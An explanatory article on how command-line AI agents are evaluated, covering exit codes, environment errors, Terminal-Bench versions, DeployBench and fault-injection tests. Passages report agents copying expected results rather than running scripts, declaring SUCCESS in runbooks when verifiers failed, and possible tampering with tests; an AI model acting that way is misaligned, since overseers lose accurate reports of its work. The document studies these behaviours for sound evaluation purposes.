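# Evaluating AI agents at the command line: recovering from environment errors and finding files

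## How an agent works at a command line and what can go wrong

A command-line agent is a language model that works on a computer by issuing text commands, reading the output and deciding what to issue next. Coding products such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI work this way, and people use them to fix bugs, install software, analyse data and administer machines. To measure such an agent, an evaluator gives it a task on a prepared machine, then checks whether the machine ends up in the required state. Most benchmarks report little besides the pass rate, which is the share of runs that pass this check.

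While working toward that final state, the agent may encounter missing programs, broken installations, wrong file paths and refused permissions. These are environment errors, which are failures that arise from the state of the machine. How the agent responds to one can determine whether the run succeeds.

### One turn of the loop

A model can only propose commands, and other software has to run them and return the output, as OpenAI explains in an account of its own shell tool. That software is the scaffold, which many writers call the harness. It also supplies the model's instructions and tools, so a test result always reflects the model and scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes both in its definition of what evaluators evaluate.

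At the start of each turn, the scaffold sends the model the task and the record of everything so far, and the model writes a command. The scaffold passes the command to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands and starts other programs, and waits for the command to finish. It then adds the printed output to the record, usually with the exit code, a number from 0 to 255 that a command returns when it ends. The next turn begins with this longer record.

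According to *Exit Status*, a page of GNU's manual for the Bash shell, a command's exit status is zero if it succeeded and nonzero if it failed. Bash returns 127 if it cannot find the command, 126 if it finds the file but cannot execute it, and 128 plus N if signal N ended the command.

The agent's loop does not pause when a command fails. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) stress in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that the failure reaches the model only as text in the history, alongside everything else it has to read. The model can overlook that text or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

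The loop normally ends when the model stops issuing commands and writes a closing message, as OpenAI describes for Codex. It can also end when the agent reaches a limit. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list a maximum number of steps, a timeout and a cap on cost. A time budget limits how long the agent may run, and a token budget limits how much text, counted in word fragments, the model may process. After the loop ends, a verifier, which is a program that checks the final state of the environment, marks the run as passed or failed. Each task in Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark for these agents, has its own environment, a set of tests for the verifier to run and a solution that a human has checked.

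### A session with a missing program

Suppose a task asks for the number of pages in a PDF file. The evaluator has prepared a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs that can be discarded after the run. The following session is invented:

```
$ pwd
/app
[exit code 0]

$ pdfinfo ../data/report.pdf
bash: pdfinfo: command not found
[exit code 127]
```

The first command prints the working directory, the folder from which the shell interprets file names. The second command uses a relative path, which starts from the working directory, goes up one level and then down into `data`. The absolute path `/data/report.pdf` starts from the top of the file system and leads to the same file from any working directory.

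The second command fails before anything opens the PDF. Bash searched the directories listed in the PATH variable for a program called `pdfinfo` and found none. According to Red Hat, exit code 127 means that the program either does not exist or is somewhere outside PATH. A script in the working directory produces the same code if the user types its name without a path.

How much the working directory matters depends on the scaffold. mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small scaffold, runs every command as an independent process, so a change of directory in one command does not carry over to the next. Terminus, Terminal-Bench's own scaffold, is meant as a neutral test-bed. It gives the model a live terminal window and lets it send keystrokes. The directory persists between commands, but so do problems left by earlier commands. For example, a program that is waiting for input keeps waiting and reads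 the next command as its input.

After the `pdfinfo` error, the agent can run the same command again. Nothing on the machine has changed, so the result will be the same. An evaluator reading the record can see that the output did not change what the agent did, though one repetition is weak evidence of anything. A long series is stronger evidence, but it can occur even when the model has noticed the problem. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes a run in which the agent correctly wrote that its terminal was stuck in an unfinished block of input, then sent the same interrupt commands repeatedly until the environment timed out.

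The agent can also install the missing command or find a substitute. On Debian and Ubuntu systems, `pdfinfo` belongs to a package (a bundle of files that an installer fetches and unpacks) with a different name, `poppler-utils`. An agent that installs this package has identified the cause of the error and knows something about the system. Counting the pages with a few lines of Python is equally good here, and may be better if the container has no network. The evaluator still has to check whether the agent or its scaffold fixed the problem. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) advises scaffold builders to have their tools install a missing dependency on first use and then retry. Under such a scaffold, the model might never see the error, so a pass would not be evidence that it could have handled one.

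The third response is to stop and report that the program is missing. The agent is right to do this if the container has no network, no other PDF tool and no Python, though the verifier will still mark the run as failed. If the agent stops without trying anything, it has given up too early. In an example from the first release of Terminal-Bench, Terminus with GPT-4.1 was building a Linux kernel and chose on its own to install the text editor `nano`. It could not operate the interactive screen and gave up, although it could have started over with another tool.

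A response can also rest on a wrong diagnosis, which none of these labels captures. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Failure as a Process*, involving Gemini 2.5 Pro in the mini-SWE scaffold. The task required a shared directory at `/srv/shared`. The agent began its first command with `sudo`, a program that runs a command with administrator rights, and the shell reported `sudo: not found`. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, meaning the right to read, change or execute something, and eventually built the directory under its own home folder. Before that, its second command had told the shell to create `/srv/shared` and, only if this succeeded, to add a user group with `sudo`. The only error was again about `sudo`, so the agent almost certainly had permission to create the directory and had already done so.

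### Where an error comes from

The line `command not found` has at least three possible origins, and they call for different verdicts on the agent.

An error may be the agent's own mistake, such as a misspelt name. *ReTerm* (2026), on training terminal agents to recover, divides an agent's own errors into planning, tool use, implementation, verification and resource management. A defect in a script that the agent submits is an implementation error, not a tool-use error. An error is not a verification error merely because the agent spots it but cannot repair it.

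An environment error may be an intended part of the task. According to the survey *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), SetupBench partly tests whether an agent can prepare a working environment. Other benchmarks break tools on purpose. It is fair to count it against an agent if it fails to get past such an obstacle.

It may also be an accidental defect in the test. Anthropic reports an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench in which a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for the script at one particular path. An agent can do all the work and still fail, which is a spurious failure because a flaw in the test caused it, not a lack of ability.

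Evaluators have some ways to tell the last two apart. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, to prove that the task is solvable. It also says that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable agent. Both checks can miss a broken task. In the file-path example, the reference solution would pass without exposing the defect, because the person who wrote the task knows where the tests look. A few lucky guesses at the path would also lift the agent's pass rate above zero.

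Zhao and colleagues come closest to counting how common each cause is. They collected runs on Terminal-Bench from May 2025 onward, with seven models (including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) in three scaffolds. In 1,184 failed runs, they labelled the decisive error, meaning the one that in hindsight determined the failure. In 57.9% of these runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. In 32.8%, it lacked knowledge or skill. They attributed only 9.4% to the environment, a category that also includes a small number of unclassifiable cases.

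The last figure leaves out some failures in which the environment mattered. The `sudo` case, for example, began with a missing program but counts as a false assumption, because the assumption caused the run to fail. Accidental defects are also likely to be under-represented, because before labelling, the researchers set aside 1,197 runs that had ended abnormally, mainly due to faults in the infrastructure and the harness. The environment category also does not separate obstacles that a task's author put there from unintended ones.

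### What the right response would be

An error's cause determines who is to blame, but an agent in the middle of a run needs to know what to do next. For an experiment on how error messages reach a model, Woo and colleagues sorted errors by the correct next action. The table gives command-line examples for each of their four kinds.

| Kind | Correct response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | Repeat the same command | The package server drops the connection |
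| Fixable | Change the command as the error indicates | A program rejects an option and names the valid one |
| Unrecoverable | Stop and tell the user | A server demands a credential that the agent does not have |
| Ambiguous | Investigate; the context decides | A file is missing, or a command returns a non-zero exit code |

Repeating `pdfinfo` was pointless because a missing program is not a transient error. Woo and colleagues add that even after a transient error, a retry is right only if repeating the command is safe. A command that times out while writing to a database may have finished the write, so a second attempt could duplicate it.

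The boundary between fixable and unrecoverable errors is less firm at a command line than the table suggests. Woo and colleagues class a refused permission as unrecoverable, which is clearly correct for a web service that requires a token. But a shell also refuses permission when a script merely isn't marked as executable, and Red Hat gives the one-line command that fixes this. Even then, the agent may not be allowed to change the permission. If the person who set up the machine meant the refusal as a limit, working around it is a violation rather than a recovery.

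Evaluators can learn the most from ambiguous errors. Suppose the shell had found `pdfinfo`, but `pdfinfo` had reported that `report.pdf` does not exist. The agent may have mistyped the path, or used a relative path from the wrong working directory, and should correct it. An earlier step may still be producing the file, in which case the agent only needs to wait. The agent may have been supposed to create the file itself. Or the test's author may have forgotten to put the file in the container, in which case the agent can only report that it is missing. The error message is the same in every case, so the agent has to run more commands, such as listing the directory or searching for the filename, to tell them apart.

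A non-zero exit code is also ambiguous because programs use exit codes to mean different things. According to GNU, the search tool `grep` returns 0 if some line matches, 1 if none does, and 2 if there is an error. If an agent searches a log for the word "failed" and gets exit code 1, the search worked and the word is not in the log. A scaffold or analysis script that counts every non-zero code as an error will wrongly count this search as one.

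An agent can also make the opposite mistake and miss a failure. In another run that Zhao and colleagues describe, GPT-5 in the Terminus 2 scaffold used one compound command to find a code repository and change into it. The command printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong directory. The first visible error came at step 23, when a `git` command failed because it was not run inside a repository. The search had probably found nothing, in which case the rest of the compound command would simply change to the directory the agent was already in, which succeeds.

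### What a pass rate leaves out

Outcome measures, most commonly the pass rate, are based on the final state of the environment. Process measures are based on the trajectory, which is the full record of instructions, model messages, commands and outputs. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may end the transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

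A program can compute outcome measures with little effort, and they leave the agent free to solve a task in a way its author didn't anticipate. But they don't distinguish between runs that end the same way. In the PDF task, an agent that installs the missing package and counts the pages passes, and so does one that finds the expected answer in a file the evaluator left in the container. Similarly, an agent that correctly reports that the container has no way to read a PDF gets the same failing result as one that runs `pdfinfo` forty times.

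An evaluator has to care how the agent got the page count, even if a user may not, because the next machine will not already contain the answer. Kirgis and colleagues collect documented cases of such shortcuts, including agents that were supposed to reproduce figures by running scripts but copied the results from text files. They also point out that an agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a code repository, though no one would deploy the two with equal confidence.

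Even when an agent passes a task honestly, the result doesn't show the errors it made and repaired along the way. Of the 610 successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 71% contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. Two agents with equal pass rates may therefore have needed very different amounts of repair.

Bin and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in mini-SWE-agent once on each of 241 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks and reported seven process indicators alongside the official score. These included the share of environment-management commands that returned a non-zero exit code, the share of tasks with a check near the end of the run, and the share of attempted recoveries that succeeded. The agent solved 52.6% of the tasks and had a recovery rate of 79.9%. An agent can evidently repair most of what it tries to repair and still fail nearly half its tasks. The recovery rate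 deserves some caution, though, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself judged whether its recoveries had succeeded.

One of those tasks was to install a Python module called `pymagsac`. The official result was "unresolved" because the verifier could not find the module. The agent repeatedly tried to install dependencies and build the software, but 38.5% of its environment-management commands returned a non-zero exit code, and the run stopped before the agent had checked whether Python could import the module. An agent that quit after its first failed command would have received the same result.

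## Tests that ask the agent to build a working environment

Software often fails to install on a machine other than its author's, because a library has changed since the software was written or a driver is missing. An evaluator who asks an agent to install, configure or repair real software, as in the `pymagsac` task, will therefore get environment errors without having to plant them. Some benchmarks mix such tasks with others, and some contain only such tasks.

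### Terminal-Bench and its versions

Terminal-Bench is a mixed benchmark whose environments run in Docker, a program that builds and runs containers. Epoch AI explains that each task's instruction gives the goal but not the steps. To find the steps, the agent has to work out the state of the machine, including its files and running processes.

The name Terminal-Bench now covers several quite different sets of tasks. The release months in this table come from *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's sponsors.

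| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, curated tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New tasks in seven domains |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, about 20 revised |

Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench repaired unintended environment errors. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* sorts the defects into external dependencies that had changed since release, time or memory limits too tight for a valid solution, and instructions that did not match the tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Terminal-Bench (2026) adds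 that agents now solved several tasks that none had solved before. Changed dependencies are an ongoing problem for any test that involves installing software, because the agent downloads that software from servers the evaluator does not control.

By then the leading agents had similar scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. According to the benchmark's notes on version 3.0, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, both in Claude Code, were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 but 12.7 points apart on the new tasks. The best agent at launch, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, passed 34.4% of the new tasks. Some environments now consist of several networked containers, and some include GPUs. Agents have open internet access, so they can download a missing program, which an agent in a sealed container cannot do. They are told not to look for solutions to the task.

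Version 3.0 also gave the verifier its own container. At the end of a run, the required files go from the agent's container to the verifier's. This makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests and lets the maintainers regrade old runs after they correct a verifier. It also seems to limit how much of an environment the verifier can check. The verifier has access to the transferred files, which can include a database snapshot or a whole virtual machine image, but not to the machine on which the agent worked. A library that the agent installed affects the grade only if those files depend on it.

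For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench recalibrated the time and memory limits, fixed 19 tasks (Snorkel AI counts 20) and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, two provoked refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. A change in the first part of the version number now means evaluators must run the agents again, a change in the second means they must regrade existing runs, and a change in the third leaves results valid. Version 4.1, for example, has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 with updated verifiers.

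Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* has the latest ranking for version 4.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro is first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The ranking is undated, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, which suggests that the ranking is from then or later. Snorkel AI's own ranking, which lists no model released after September, puts Opus 5.5 in Claude Code first with 64.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points.

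A score means little without its version number. According to Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra in Codex scores 58.2% on version 4.0 and 87.4% on version 2.1. Fable 5 scored 34.1% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0, which added no tasks, though the two runs may have used different settings. None of these scores isolates the ability to repair an environment. The 66 tasks range from security to hardware and media, and an agent can fail one even when every program is in working order.

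### Benchmarks in which setup is the whole task

In other benchmarks, the agent receives a code repository, meaning a project's source files and their history, and must get it running. These benchmarks differ in how much is already on the machine and in what counts as proof that the code runs. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares its own benchmark with eight of these.

In SetupBench, the agent starts with a Linux sandbox and an open-source repository, and a fixed command for each task determines whether it has succeeded. EnvBench covers Python and Java repositories and relies on signals that apply to any repository, rather than checks written for each task. Wang and colleagues count successful imports, completed builds and the repository's own unit tests as signals of this kind. ResearchEnvBench uses recent AI research code in Python. Its agents start in a Docker container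 that already has the drivers for CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on GPUs. It checks each task separately, including whether the installed CUDA components are compatible.

The check a benchmark uses to decide whether an environment works determines which errors can go unnoticed. Python can import a library even if a data file the program needs is missing, or if the installed version of the library will crash ten minutes into the computation. A benchmark that checks only the import will mark both environments as working. Generic checks like this take less work, since the evaluator can apply them to hundreds of repositories without studying each one. Wang and colleagues did study each one, which is why DeployBench has only 51 tasks.

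### DeployBench

The tasks come from 49 research artifacts, dating from 2008 to 2025, which are the code and other material that researchers release with a paper. Twenty-five tasks belong to AI and machine learning, 19 to computer systems and seven to scientific computing. For each task, the agent receives the paper, the code and a fresh virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent has administrator rights, but the machine contains nothing specific to the task. In the 22 tasks that need a GPU, the agent must also install the drivers.

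Agents may not use Docker, because a container prepared by the paper's authors could already include the environment the agent is supposed to build. Five tasks also require the agent to compile and start a modified Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which a container can't do because it shares its host's kernel. Ten other tasks involve software from 2011 to 2018 that often no longer builds with current compilers and libraries.

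Wang and colleagues installed every artifact themselves and wrote a reference script for each installation. All 51 scripts passed the verifier on a fresh machine, so each task was solvable at the time. The agent has 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task.

When the agent stops or reaches a limit, a verifier it has never seen uses the resulting environment to run a short version of one of the paper's experiments, such as training a model for a single pass through the data. The verifier's first layer searches the log of this run for failures that could occur in any task, such as missing dependencies, compilation errors, crashes and running out of memory. If it finds none, the second layer looks for evidence specific to the task, such as a particular output file or a service that responds.

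Wang and colleagues tested five models in a single scaffold, OpenHands, running each model once on each task. The table also shows how many of the failed runs were self-stops, where the agent chose to end the run rather than being cut off by a time or step limit.

| Model | Pass rate | Failed runs | Self-stops among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 25 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 27 | 5 |
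| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 37 | 15 |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 45 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 47 | 42 |

The first two models are only two tasks apart, 26 against 24, which is too little to rank them after one run each. The last two are far enough behind to be ranked below them. All these results are from June 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI, Google and xAI have since released newer models.

Layer 1 caught 82 of the 181 failures: 45 crashes, 32 dependency errors and five compilation errors. The other 99, or 54.7%, passed the generic checks but failed the task-specific ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that a verifier without the second layer would have missed more than half of the failures.

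#### When agents decide that they have finished

The agent ended the run itself in 102 of the 181 failures. Wang and colleagues see this as a problem of judgment, in that agents declare the work done when it isn't. But their appendix shows that agents also ended 59 of the 74 successful runs themselves, so this is how a run normally ends. The models differ in how often they were right to stop. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left a working environment in 20 of the 25 runs it ended itself and GPT-5.3-Codex in 19 of 31, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 4 of 32 and GPT-5.4-Mini in 3 of 45. Those last two models account for 70 of the 102 failures that ended this way.

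Agents also make the opposite error, continuing to work after the environment is ready. In fifteen runs, seven of them with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent ran out of time or steps this way, but the run still passed.

Each agent also had to write a runbook, a file that describes the setup and gives its status as SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED. In the 102 self-stopped failures, the agent reported SUCCESS 60 times and PARTIAL 32 times. Wang and colleagues count both as contradicting the verifier. That seems harsh for the 32 PARTIAL reports, where the agent had told the user that something was missing. The warning was worth heeding, since only one of the 33 self-stopped runs with a PARTIAL report passed.

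Of these 102 agents, 86 had run what Wang and colleagues call a meaningful check, such as a script or program from the artifact itself. The other 16 had run only a shallow check, such as importing a module or printing a program's help text. The meaningful checks still missed the fault because they tested the wrong thing or tested less than the verifier did. Wang and colleagues call this self-validation drift.

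#### The AdaLoRA case

One of their examples involves the code for AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a large language model by training a small number of additional parameters. GPT-5.3-Codex read the repository and the paper, then created a Python environment. It installed a GPU version of the machine-learning library PyTorch and `loralib`, the package that implements the method. Then it wrote its own test, which applied a layer from `loralib` to a toy model. The test passed, and the agent wrote SUCCESS in the runbook and stopped.

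The verifier ran `run_glue.py`, the repository's script for the paper's experiment. The script was supposed to train the language model DeBERTa-v3-base for three steps on 64 examples from a standard language test. To pass, it had to finish without crashing and write new output files, including one from the part of the method that distributes the extra parameters across the model. It failed, with Python reporting that the module `huggingface_hub` was missing.

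This is one of the simplest kinds of environment error, and the message names the missing module. An agent that could install PyTorch for a GPU could very probably have fixed it. But GPT-5.3-Codex never saw the message, because its test did not run the code that needs the module, so the run is not evidence of poor recovery. The agent's mistake was to write a new test when the repository already contained the script that mattered.

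The instructions are partly to blame. The system prompt, which is the same for every task, calls for a simple smoke test (a quick check that the basics work), suggests a small demo, and forbids running the full experiments. The agent did roughly that. But the prompt also states that the user will run experiments on the machine later, so the agent should have considered whether the experiment script would start. A short trial of that script would have satisfied both instructions. Even so, some of the 102 self-stops may reflect a lenient reading of the prompt more than an inability to tell when an environment works.

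The case also shows two problems with the counts. Layer 1 should catch a generic failure like a missing module, yet Wang and colleagues report that this one surfaced in layer 2. At least some of the 99 failures that got past the generic checks were therefore ordinary dependency errors, and the 54.7% overstates how often an environment looked sound but did the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues also list toy examples among the shallow checks but record no shallow check for GPT-5.3-Codex, so they evidently did not apply the distinction between meaningful and shallow checks strictly.

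### What agents did after a failed command

DeployBench also has one of the larger counts of how agents respond to errors. Wang and colleagues collected 2,809 failed commands, 463 from successful runs (about six per run) and 2,346 from failed runs (about 13 per run). They counted a command as failed if it returned a non-zero exit code or ended in a soft timeout, meaning OpenHands stopped waiting while the command was still running. A program then gave each failed command one of five labels, according to what the agent did next.

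| Label | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Inspect | One of the next three actions reads something, with a command such as `cat`, `grep` or `ls` |
| Adapt | The agent changes a version, cleans up a build or moves on to a different command that installs, builds, configures or runs something |
| Loop | The agent keeps waiting after a soft timeout, or keeps failing with at most two forms of command |
| Abort/Finish | The agent issues no further command or writes the runbook |
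| Other | The agent repeats exactly the same command, or no other condition applies |

In successful runs, the agent inspected something or adapted its command after 52.9% of failed commands, compared with 36.3% in failed runs. It got into a loop after 41.0% of failed commands in successful runs and 56.9% in failed ones. Wang and colleagues infer that agents need better log reading and better decisions about retrying, not just more time.

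The advice is sensible, but these numbers support it only weakly. Keyword rules assigned the labels based on what the agent typed, so the labels don't show whether it understood the output. An agent that runs `ls` out of habit after an error is labeled Inspect, even if it ignores the result. The rules also run in a fixed order and check for exact repetition before most other conditions, so an agent that ran `pdfinfo` forty times in a row would mostly be labeled Other and hardly ever Loop.

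Soft timeouts cause more trouble. Suppose an agent starts compiling a Linux kernel, and OpenHands stops waiting before the compiler has finished. If the agent sends an empty input to check for new output, that counts as a loop under the rules. But the agent is right to wait, because restarting or changing the build would waste the work already done.

Most of these cases come from Gemini-3.1-Pro, which accounts for 1,748 of the 2,809 failed commands and 1,294 of the 1,525 loops. OpenHands lets a model set how long it will wait for a command. GPT-5.3-Codex did so every time, while Gemini-3.1-Pro did so in only 2% of its calls, and nearly half of its shell commands ended in a soft timeout. Without Gemini-3.1-Pro, loops fall from 54% to 22% of failed commands, and inspecting and adapting rises to 65%. Wang and colleagues do not break down the labels by both model and outcome, so it is unclear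 how much of the difference between successful and failed runs would remain within any one model.

GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the most passes, inspected something after 136 of its 189 failed commands. Grok-4.20, which had very few passes, stopped or went on to write its report after 70 of its 192 failed commands. The two sets of commands are not strictly comparable, because Grok-4.20 tended to chain many operations in one shell command. It averaged 10.4 commands per task, containing 115.3 separate operations. A chain returns a single exit code, which may not reflect an early failure, depending on how the agent joined the parts.

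### Realistic obstacles that differ from run to run

The main advantage of these tests is that they present obstacles people also face. In one DeployBench task, based on the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, agents that failed had the wrong version of the Theano library, lacked the CUDA toolkit, and had an outdated copy of a companion library. People who try to run old research code will recognise this combination of problems, which a test author would be unlikely to invent.

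It is harder to say how far such combinations explain failure. Wang and colleagues had a Codex agent diagnose every failed run, then sorted the causes into five groups, including package versions, GPU setup and the building of compiled code. The 19 tasks that no model solved involved 3.5 groups on average, against 2.6 for the 31 tasks that some models solved and others failed. They interpret this as evidence that the unsolved tasks combine more kinds of difficulty. But they counted a group for a task if it appeared in any failed run, so tasks with more failed runs had more chances to add groups. Each unsolved task had five failed runs, while the others had fewer than three on average, so part of the difference would arise even if the tasks were equally difficult.

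Realistic tests also give the evaluator less control, because an agent's own choices determine which errors it meets. An agent that picks the right version of a library at the first attempt has nothing to recover from, while one that picks the wrong version and spends half an hour repairing the consequences may show excellent recovery before it runs out of time. A small number of failed commands can therefore mean either that the agent knew the software well or, as in the AdaLoRA case, that it never ran the part that would have failed.

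When two agents meet the same error, the outcome may depend on what they know about software. Wang and colleagues give the example of SILT, a data-storage system from 2011. Its code no longer compiles, partly because the TBB library has dropped features that SILT relies on. GPT-5.4-Mini corrected the simple errors but could not replace the missing TBB features. It stopped and reported PARTIAL. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that recreated the old features with modern ones, changed eight other source files, and passed.

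GPT-5.4-Mini handled the error fairly well. It identified the cause, tried a reasonable repair and told the user the truth about the result, but it lacked the skill to write the replacement code. Anyone who treats the pass rate as a measure of recovery will mistake that lack of programming skill for a failure to deal with errors. The two leading models' results show a similar effect across whole fields. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 13 of the 25 AI tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only eight, but in computer systems DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 12 of 19 and GPT-5.3-Codex ten. Different knowledge of the software is a more likely explanation than DeepSeek-V4-Pro being better at recovering from errors in one field and worse in the other.

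To compare recovery alone, an evaluator has to give every agent the same obstacle, preferably one they all know enough to overcome. EnConda-Bench partly does this by inserting realistic errors into a project's installation instructions.

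## Tests that break something on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately breaking a tool, file or instruction to see how a system responds. Engineers used it on ordinary software long before language models, for instance by causing controlled failures in a live service to find weaknesses before customers did. It lets evaluators give every agent the same fault, whereas the errors an agent meets in a natural setup task depend on its own choices.

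In the PDF task, for example, the evaluator first runs the agent on a clean version in which `pdfinfo` works. If the agent fails with a working tool, its results can't show whether it recovers from errors. The evaluator then deletes `pdfinfo` and changes nothing else. Someone confirms that the task can still be solved, perhaps by counting the pages with a Python library in the container. The agent attempts both versions several times, and the evaluator compares the results.

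### What the existing tests break

EnConda-Bench is the closest of these tests to ordinary command-line work. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*. They took READMEs with working installation instructions from 323 repositories and planted errors in them, such as a wrong path or an unsupported Python version. This produced 4,201 faulty READMEs with 9,471 errors in total. The agent must write a shell script that installs the project, and the script then runs in a Docker container.

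Three other tests break functions that the agent can call. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents 830 questions about databases and 4,450 Python functions to answer them with. The agents write Python code and have no shell. Each question has at least two solutions. For example, one function returns the salaries of everyone who reports to a named manager, and combining two other functions gives the same answer. Whichever correct function an agent tries first always returns an error, so the agent has to find another solution.

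*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, which has 270 simulated tools for jobs such as booking a flight or sending an email. Each tool returns its answer from a fixed table. Agents attempt 400 tasks, first without faults and then with four kinds of fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, whose environments are Python objects that imitate a file system, a trading platform and other services. Each run has one fault, which occurs once: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value in a normal-looking result. Other researchers call this test Loud/Quiet.

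| Test | What the agent acts on | Models | Comparison with clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hell or High Water, August 2025 | Python functions that query databases | Five, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Overall accuracy |
| EnConda-Bench, October 2025 | A real shell in a container | GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | None in the main results |
| ToolMaze, June 2026 | Simulated tools | Nine, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Overall success rate |
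| Loud/Quiet, October 2026 | Simulated services | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning | Final state, run by run |

### Making sure that the fault is the only one, and that it bites

The clean version of a task may already contain unintended faults, like the defects Buchanan and colleagues found in Terminal-Bench 2.0. One verifier required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. If an evaluator removed a program from that task, an agent could work around the removal and still fail. Clean and faulty runs should also take place in the same period, because an update on a package server between them could look like an effect of the planted fault.

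A planted error also has to cause a failure. For EnConda-Bench, two language models inserted a pair of errors into each README, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote an installation script from the result. If the script worked, Kuang and colleagues treated the error as invalid. They deliberately used a weak model because a stronger one might have corrected the error without comment. But a weak model can also fail through its own mistakes, so they also required that repairing the error let installation get past the affected step. Of 1,772 faulty READMEs, 1,230 passed these checks and a further review by a model and by people. The researchers then split and combined the errors to make the final 4,201 READMEs.

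Even a harmful fault doesn't affect an agent that never reaches it. An agent that counts the pages in Python from the start won't notice that `pdfinfo` is missing. Kraishan attached the missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults to functions in the reference solution, yet they took effect in only 71% and 74% of runs, respectively. He excluded the other runs, which is reasonable for a study of how agents respond, but the analysis therefore covers only runs in which the agent's own choices led it to the fault.

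Hell or High Water and ToolMaze avoid this by attaching the fault to whichever suitable function the agent tries first. Agents may then face different problems. In Hell or High Water, the remaining solution was a single function for 545 questions with Llama 3.1 but for only 355 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, because the two models had started with different functions.

### The paired recovery rate

The paired recovery rate is the share of tasks passed clean that the agent also passes with the fault. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once in each version:

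| | Passed with fault | Failed with fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed clean | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Failed clean | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

The paired recovery rate is 45 out of 70, or 64%. Dividing the two pass totals gives a crude ratio of 49 to 70, or 70%, which is higher because it includes four tasks that the agent passed only with the fault. The agent probably passes these four tasks on some attempts and fails them on others. A fault can occasionally help by forcing an agent off a bad route, but breaking a program seldom makes a task easier.

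The same variation must explain some of the 25 tasks that the agent passed only without the fault. If an agent passes a task half the time, it will fail the next run after half of its clean passes, even if that run has no fault. Chance therefore pulls the paired rate below 100% even when the fault is harmless. In the crude ratio, lucky and unlucky runs tend to cancel out. But that ratio doesn't show which tasks the fault affected, and it counts four passes as recoveries on tasks that the agent had failed in the clean run.

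A second clean run provides the missing baseline. If the agent passes 60 of the 70 tasks again, it would also pass about 60 with a harmless fault, so the real fault caused about 15 failures, not 25. More repeats let the evaluator estimate a pass rate for each task. A drop from ten passes in ten attempts to four is strong evidence that the fault affects that task, while a drop from six to five is not. The evaluator should select tasks using one set of clean runs and measure the baseline with another, because some of the selected tasks will have passed by luck.

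Kraishan found that two clean runs by the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value matched a clean run in 59% to 60% of cases, so none of these faults had a clear effect relative to that baseline. Measured against 100%, each would seem to ruin four runs in ten. Only a missing tool had a clear effect, with a match rate of 39.9%. These figures are not paired recovery rates, because they measure whether final states match, not whether the agent passed. A run that ends in the same wrong state as the clean run counts as recovered.

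ToolMaze scores also seem to vary a good deal between runs. Zhu and colleagues list two clean success rates for each model, apparently from separate runs with the same prompt. On the 100 tasks in which a failed step has a simple substitute, Qwen3.6-27B scored 33% in one and 47% in the other. If this model's score fell ten points after a fault, that variation alone could easily explain the drop.

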